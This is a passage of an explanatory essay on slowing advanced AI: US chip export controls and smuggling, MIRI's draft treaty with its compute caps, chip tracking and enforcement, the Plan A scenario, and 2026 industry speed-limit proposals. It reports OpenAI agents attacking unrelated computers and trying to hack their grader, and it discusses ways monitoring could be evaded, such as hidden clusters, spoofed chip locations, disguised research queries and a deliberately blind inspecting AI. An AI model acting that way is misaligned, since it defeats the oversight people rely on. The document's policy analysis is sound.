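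Officials added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "high fence around a small yard", as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. In its last days the Biden administration expanded the controls with a "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, urged officials to replace the rule with a similar system, do more about smuggling, and use chips as leverage in negotiations.

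President Trump instead began charging for access. In August 2025 his administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December he announced that American companies could sell more powerful chips there, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25% share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).

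The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complains that China gave little in return for the chips and didn't even want them. Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy from Nvidia, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes, but the companies seem to have wanted the chips. They reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

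The latest change instead tightened the controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that uses controlled chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass a law by the end of the year that blocks sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another bill would stop ASML from selling China the best chipmaking machines still allowed, which use an older kind of ultraviolet light.

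The controls have held down the number of chips in China far more than the quality of its AI. A Commerce Department official said that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make only 200,000 advanced ones in 2025. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites other estimates of up to a million, compared with roughly ten million from Nvidia. Yet by March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a measure in Stanford's AI Index, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the controls' results "patchy" but not a failure.

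### China's rare-earth licences

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths. These are 17 metals, most of them fairly common, that go into the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines and fighter jets. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, largely because foreign refiners could not match its prices.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. It granted the licences slowly. In May, China's magnet exports were about 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run out of parts. In October, Chinese officials copied the American method of controlling goods made in other countries. They announced that foreign companies would need a licence even to sell some of their own products abroad, if Chinese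 rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value.

Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. The United States suspended a rule that extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its new restrictions, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). China's restrictions had won a concession within a month, which the American chip controls had not done in three years. The comparison is a little unfair, because American officials were mainly trying to slow China down and had not asked for much in exchange.

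China's restriction of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over some islands, suggests how long export controls stay effective. Japanese companies redesigned products to use less of these metals, and Japan paid for a mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia. Over the next decade or so, China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60%, a big drop that still left Japan dependent on China.

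### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers can fit a server with eight top AI chips, worth perhaps $300,000, into a small van. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He told the senators that Nvidia had developed technology to detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips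 to a customer it thought would divert them.

Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. According to McGuire, who draws on reporting by the New York Times, its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company three weeks after the United States banned AI chip sales to firms headquartered in China. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became an approved Nvidia partner. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it then received billions of dollars in financing and bought AI chips worth billions. The sellers didn't need a licence because, on paper, Megaspeed wasn't Chinese. Huang said he had not believed it was diverting chips to China. Senators pressed him on how many chips Megaspeed had received, but McGuire found his answers evasive, and the number that reached China is still unknown.

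Chinese companies could also get computing power without moving any chips. Until last month, they could legally rent American chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train a model there over the internet. Customs officers could not have caught this, because only data crossed the border. Anyone who read the rules carefully could see the loophole, but the government took years to close it.

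### China's own factories

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories make their best chips with older ASML machines. They print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

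China's chip supply has to grow quickly just to keep its share of the world total, because supply elsewhere is growing too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's chip industry only doubled its output every year, it would fall further behind.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, counting what they rent abroad:

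| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and rent chips to China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls make a large difference in 2027. By 2030, the success of China's factories matters at least as much as American policy. Strict controls with fast Chinese growth then lead to the same fivefold gap as loose controls with slow growth.

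### Better methods

The controls limit chips, but developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer of them, which is called algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated this progress at about sixfold a year, so a level of ability that takes six million chip-hours to reach this year would take about one million next year.

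Suppose that training a dangerous AI would take R operations with today's methods, that export controls hold a rival to C operations, and that methods improve by a factor of a each year. The rival can build the dangerous AI after t years, where

t = log(R / C) / log(a)

If R is 10²⁸ and C is 10²⁶, the rival starts with a hundredth of what it needs. The requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁶ after two. It reaches the rival's limit after two years and seven months, without the rival gaining any chips. A limit ten times tighter would have delayed this by only another 15 months.

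The same arithmetic makes Rhodium's gaps look smaller. If methods improve sixfold a year, they make up for a 17-fold gap in about 19 months and a threefold gap in about seven. The strictest and loosest outcomes for 2030 therefore differ by roughly a year of such progress.

This matters less to someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, because American developers use the better methods too. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that advantage after both sides improve. But being built second does not make a dangerous AI any safer, so export controls on their own only delay the end of the two years and seven months.

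Recent evidence suggests that methods matter even more than people had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. The article is mainly about how AI companies might limit their own speed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

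About 32,000 H200s running at 40% of their top speed could do that many operations in three months. That is under a quarter of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, though many of those were probably weaker than H200s and they won't all have ended up in the same place. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models may well have used more.

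One reason to think export controls will stay effective for longer than the simple formula implies is that some algorithmic improvements only work well at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% of the work in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A rival with few chips would gain little from it.

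The other is that researchers need chips to find better methods in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing power for experiments would then progress about 35% as fast as the leader. It would need nearly three years to find the sixfold gain that the leader finds in one, and the wait in the example would grow from two and a half years to about seven. If AI systems do most of the research, the rival will also be short of labour, because its AI researchers run on chips too.

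This helps only if the rival has to find the methods itself. Companies publish some of them, employees take others to new jobs, and spies can steal the rest. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so controlling chips still has some value. But methods are much easier to smuggle than chips, and a government would have to keep them secret too to get the full seven years.

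### Threatening to throttle

American officials have mostly used the controls to stay ahead of China. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use them to get an agreement under which both countries slow down. They think China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious targets are chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

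Like Schelling's threats, this one also needs a believable promise, and the promise may be the harder part. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an AI slowdown and asking the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts who spoke to Qi (2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

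Goldstein and Salib's proposal has an advantage here, since a mutual deal would give China something that the plan in Amodei's essay would not. But American presidents would have to keep the deal for years, and chip policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

China might also refuse because it doesn't want limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out that nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience with AI.

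China could also respond to a threat with one of its own. If the United States restricted chip exports, China could restrict exports of magnets. American carmakers would feel the effects within weeks, while a chip shortage might take a year or more to slow Chinese AI. A general break in trade would hurt everyone. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) estimates that cutting most economic ties with China would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Given that cost, China might not believe an American president who threatened to do it.

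Some people doubt that the threat is needed. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down have misjudged China's capabilities. If so, American companies could slow down for a while without a deal, though the small gap on Stanford's measure makes that look risky.

Timing is also difficult. A threat to withhold chips is strongest while China can't make enough of its own, so each year of progress in Shenzhen weakens it. Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that selling chips keeps China dependent, which would make a later threat stronger. Their opponents reply that every chip sold now makes a Chinese superintelligence more likely. Both could be right, in which case the best policy would depend on how soon the government means to use its leverage.

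### The four questions

People can follow the steps of an export control. The full rules are long and change often, but a trade lawyer can explain any part of them, and the basic requirement is that companies get government permission before selling chips or chipmaking machines to certain buyers. The principle is also familiar, since armies have long cut off each other's supplies.

It is also hard to hide something harmful in the text of a licensing rule. The worst flaws in the American controls were gaps that a careful reader could have found, such as those that let Chinese companies rent chips or buy them through a firm in Singapore. Enforcement is easier to corrupt than the text, and studying the rule would not reveal the corruption. Rhodium describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the officials in charge.

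The main effects are predictable for the first year or two. A country that can't buy or make the best chips will have fewer of them. Experts disagree even about whether the controls will help or hurt over ten years. Just Security published an argument that banning weaker chips may be counterproductive because it pushes China to build an independent industry. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, however, China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls. Steinfeld (2025) accepts the government's aims but finds that in many ways the controls fail to achieve them or risk failing.

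The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. The Chinese government was subsidising chipmakers by 2014, but Chinese companies mostly kept buying better foreign chips while they could. The controls gave those companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, which brought the chipmakers customers they had been unable to win. Nobody knows how much faster the industry has grown as a result, and the answer could determine whether the gap in 2030 is 17-fold or fivefold. By the strict definition, a plan that relies on these controls for a decade is therefore opaque, even though a newspaper reader can understand every step.

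## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Export controls slow one country but leave the other free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, would hold both to the same limits. It is the most detailed proposal so far for ending the acute risk period by means people already understand. It has fifteen articles, the same number as the Biological Weapons Convention, but they are much longer, and the drafters explain their reasons for each.

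The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in as many other countries as they could. The drafters think that if American companies stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. An executive council, with the two countries as its first members, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body would organise inspections and keep the rules up to date.

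### Caps on training

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, and sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs permission. The developer has to show inspectors all the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

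Companies had already passed the first cap. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. People could go on using these models, since many are public and nobody can recall them. The cap on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

The drafters would rather limit what a model can do than how many operations are used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or knows how much training would produce a dangerous one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The drafters acknowledge that the numbers in the draft are guesses. The head of the technical body could change them immediately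 in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a cap on training if they don't know where the chips are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are a good place to start because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of them, and they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

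The draft measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them over the internet. Few private individuals own that much equipment, and the drafters think smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

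Large data centres are easy to find. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need power lines visible in satellite pictures. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, in case somebody had secretly turned one into a data centre. To find a hundred chips in an ordinary office, the authorities would need sales records, tips from employees and undercover operations against smugglers.

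New chips would be easier to track. Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore connect small groups of chips to each other with slow cables, so that ChatGPT could keep answering questions but OpenAI would struggle to train its successor. If no method gave the inspectors enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

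### The largest unmonitored cluster

How long would someone with 16 H100s need to break the main cap? In the fast, low-precision arithmetic that developers can use for training, an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The drafters assume that it reaches half of that in practice:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

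A cheat would have to keep the project secret for all that time. But methods would keep improving. The drafters use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years the cluster could match a model trained at today's cap in 81 days, a ninth of the time. At the newer estimate of a sixfold fall each year, it would take 20 days.

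The table compares clusters of different sizes and gives the drafters' deadline for finding each one. Each deadline roughly matches the time that cluster would need to reach the cap.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Deadline for finding it | Time to reach the cap today | Time to match that model in two years (threefold progress) | Time to match it in two years (sixfold progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
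| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 13 days | 3 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 81 days | 20 days |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | 3.6 years | 11 months |

The two-year deadline contradicts Article V of the draft, which gives countries only 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit. Two years is probably more realistic, but the methods may have improved a lot by then.

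To keep the original two-year delay, the technical body would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years of threefold annual progress. With sixfold annual progress, the limit would have to fall below half an H100, and inspectors would soon be checking home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They suggest that eight H100s might be a better limit, but halving the limit offsets less than eight months of progress at the slower rate.

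The cap on further training is easier to break. A cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10²³ operations in 73 days, so somebody could secretly use existing methods to make large changes to a powerful public model in that time.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Developers may also learn to train one model across many distant sites. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s each could then reach the main cap in about a week, if they lost no time communicating. Counting chips can't prevent either advance, so the treaty has to restrict research as well.

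### Restricting research

Article VIII covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars, would stay legal.

The drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they point to precedents. Under a 1946 American law, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Nobody knows whether the US Supreme Court would uphold this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the court could rule.

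The draft gives only broad categories of research and leaves a committee to decide what falls into them. This is a serious gap, because a mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices may not know whether it will help someone build a superintelligence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also leaves open what to ban and asks how governments could check compliance.

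He lists 28 methods. Governments could interview researchers, reward whistleblowers, search offices, or run fake secret projects to catch people willing to join a real one. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. AI companies that kept operating could have inspectors on their staff and an AI that reads all their code.

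Small experiments would be the hardest to detect. About half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and the draft would let a researcher own that many without inspection. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so the researcher would still need a big cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check every large training run for unfamiliar methods. Anyone who made a discovery on a hidden cluster would then risk exposure by using it on a monitored one.

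Most researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher informally guesses that the world would put 1% to 10% as much effort into advanced AI research as before. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a sixfold yearly improvement would become one of about 20%. After two years, the 16-chip cluster would still need 17 months to match a model at the cap, compared with 20 days without the slowdown. Progress might slow less than this, because the remaining researchers could still choose the most promising ideas.

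The estimate also assumes that people do the research. Once an AI can do it, a secret project needs chips and a copy of the model, and has no employees who might reveal it. Scher thinks secret data centres are the most difficult problem, and he remains unsure how easy a research ban would be to enforce.

This problem has grown since the drafters wrote the treaty. In 2025, they could say that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to a superintelligence. Since then, AIs have taken on a growing share of Anthropic's research. Inspectors would now need to check both whether anyone is training new models and what people ask finished ones to do. Software can scan the questions and answers for forbidden research, but users can disguise it.

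### Missing science and missing permission

Some of the tools for checking compliance with a treaty are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Linking groups of chips with slow cables would need only small changes to existing equipment. Engineers could probably take less than two years to design and test a tamper-resistant device that records what a chip does, and could then attach it to chips already in use.

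A chip could also prove its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply in its place and take the chip elsewhere. Many of the other methods also needed years of development.

Scher and Thiergart argue that better access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that don't trust a sensor in a data centre can send a person to look, which requires money and permission but no new discovery. The rule about switching off chips has a similar effect. If inspectors can't work out how to check a data centre, its chips are switched off, and the owner loses some income but the treaty still holds.

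Even an inspector who can see every line of code and every chip can't predict which abilities a new model will have, so nobody can be sure that 10²⁴ operations is a safe cap. The technical body would also need to know that a model is incapable of AI research before allowing people to run it, but nobody can reliably show this. Both problems need better science. Finding every small cluster may be impossible without searching people's homes.

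The drafters could have avoided some of this uncertainty by requiring countries to destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. A government that wanted to cheat might then need a decade to rebuild. The drafters decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, which is partly why the treaty depends on difficult checks.

### Suspicion, force and withdrawal

A country that its partners suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so as the draft stands, China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union had the same veto over complaints about biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no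 right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though no country has ever requested such an inspection.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, any member could launch a cyberattack on an illegal project, seize its chips or bomb it. The attacker would not need the council's permission but would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules resemble Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for mutual sabotage, but improve on it by making the forbidden acts easier to recognise and by adding a promise to stop once the danger is over. It is still hard to believe that a nuclear power would not retaliate if a rival bombed its data centres.

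A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. The drafters acknowledge that such rules may not be enough. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To make leaving harder, the United States and China could each install switches that could permanently disable the other's chips.

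Governments would not have to accept all this at once. The drafters describe a possible sequence of six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels and warn each other before training large models.
3. They negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them.
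4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work out how to make superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world builds it.

The fifth stage depends on discoveries nobody has made. But if the ban held while researchers looked for them, the acute risk period would already be over.

A gradual start also gives governments time to cheat. As Scher pointed out in his talk, a country that expects inspectors in a year may build a secret data centre before they arrive.

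### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a less complete halt in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, explained the plan in July 2026 in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would regulate its own companies, but every government could see what the others were doing. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the computing power they had added since it began. To make that destruction possible without a war, the United States could build new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments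 could declare. Equipment for checking these centres would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one.

The two plans differ most in what they allow. MIRI's draft would stop general AI from improving, while Plan A would let it improve slowly under supervision. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, argues that the details of a slowdown matter more than having one at all. The writer gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. The chance falls to 50% with ten years of strict computing limits that make no exception for safety research, and to 20% with no slowdown. These are guesses, and the highest depends on governments doing a difficult job well.

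A plain cap on training is easier to check than Plan A. An inspector can count operations without understanding the research, but has to understand it to judge whether an experiment will make AI safer or more powerful. MIRI's draft is a compromise, with caps on training, exceptions for safety tests, and a committee to judge the research.

### Cheating and surveillance

One objection to Plan A applies at least as strongly to MIRI's treaty. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expects China to sign a deal and run a secret project anyway, since the deal would slow American companies either way. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is a reasonable answer for Plan A, but it does not work for MIRI's treaty, which would halt the open projects and so let even a slow secret project eventually overtake them.

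MIRI's draft treaty relies instead on catching cheats and on persuading governments that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. Leaders who believe this have little reason to cheat, but those who think their own scientists could control a superintelligence have a very strong reason to.

Other critics object to the monitoring itself. Some called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post defends the rules with a story about a Washington insider who was tired of hearing technology companies insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. This defence works well for inspecting a few thousand data centres, which most people will never enter, but less well for MIRI's research rules, which would let officials interview scientists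 and track where they work.

The drafters accept that governments could abuse these powers but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They also say their definition of AI may be too broad, since it might cover spellcheckers.

At the end of his talk, Scher listed what the treaty still lacked: first political will, then reliable ways to find small data centres and enforce the research ban. He also feared that governments would act too late. Earlier, he had compared the market for CFCs, worth around $10 billion when governments restricted them, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, but the gap gives some idea of how much more money a ban on advanced AI would put at risk.

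### How much of the treaty people can understand

The treaty is long, and the drafters have left many technical details for later, but people can follow its steps. Lawyers, chip engineers and inspectors can each check the part they know, as specialists do with the drawings for an office tower. Its principles are also familiar. Training a powerful AI takes a lot of computing power, and governments have decades of experience inspecting dangerous industries.

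The main effects are harder to predict. Very large training runs would become difficult to hide, but nobody can predict how fast secret research would make small ones dangerous. The treaty is therefore an opaque plan by the strict definition.

Harm is more likely to be hidden in the treaty's equipment than in its text. A switch for disabling a rival's chips could contain a back door, and an AI that reads companies' code could deliberately overlook something. Inspectors might be unable to rule out either problem, just as the cryptographers who studied Dual_EC_DRBG could not rule out a back door in it. Governments could use people and simpler devices instead, but the checks would be slower and would miss more.

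Staff at Yudkowsky's own institute wrote such a plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. If they are right, an act can be powerful enough to stop superintelligence while using only principles people already know, which contradicts the simple version of the claim that such an act must be incomprehensible.

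The draft treaty is consistent with item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, which exempts anything people could do now. Because people wrote the treaty, it also doesn't imply that people could check a plan from a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky is not among the drafters, and he used to doubt that governments would accept a ban strong enough to work. The drafters believe governments would accept one if they understood the danger, but agree that governments are not yet willing.

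## Speed limits proposed by AI companies in 2026

MIRI's treaty would stop general AI from improving. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies began to discuss something weaker, a limit on how fast it improves. A speed limit is a simple rule, but it requires a way to measure speed, and the companies don't agree on what to measure for AI.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips, called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared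 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this could break the law without government support, since competition rules often forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products.
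3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies. These agreements form a ladder, from bans on a few narrow dangers up to a full pause.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

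In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, pace the most advanced AI, and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development.

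### The response

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both reacted favourably to the plan. Karpf agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company obeys the same limit, the leader is likely to stay ahead. Amodei presents this as an advantage because the United States would keep its lead. But it also gives China little reason to join, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script.

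*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

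Amodei's first step has made the most progress. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and a notice on Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot of a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Evaluators can help enforce a speed limit, but someone still has to set one.

The third step has barely begun. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI. In his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline could help officials in Beijing tell an escaped American AI from deliberate sabotage. It resembles the secure communication channels in the second stage of MIRI's sequence, which come before any limit on training.

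### A limit on prediction errors

The most specific proposal for a speed limit came from OpenAI on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies measure progress by pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

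loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. "Perplexity" is the same measurement on a different scale.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

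OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

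He proposes that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until people get better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

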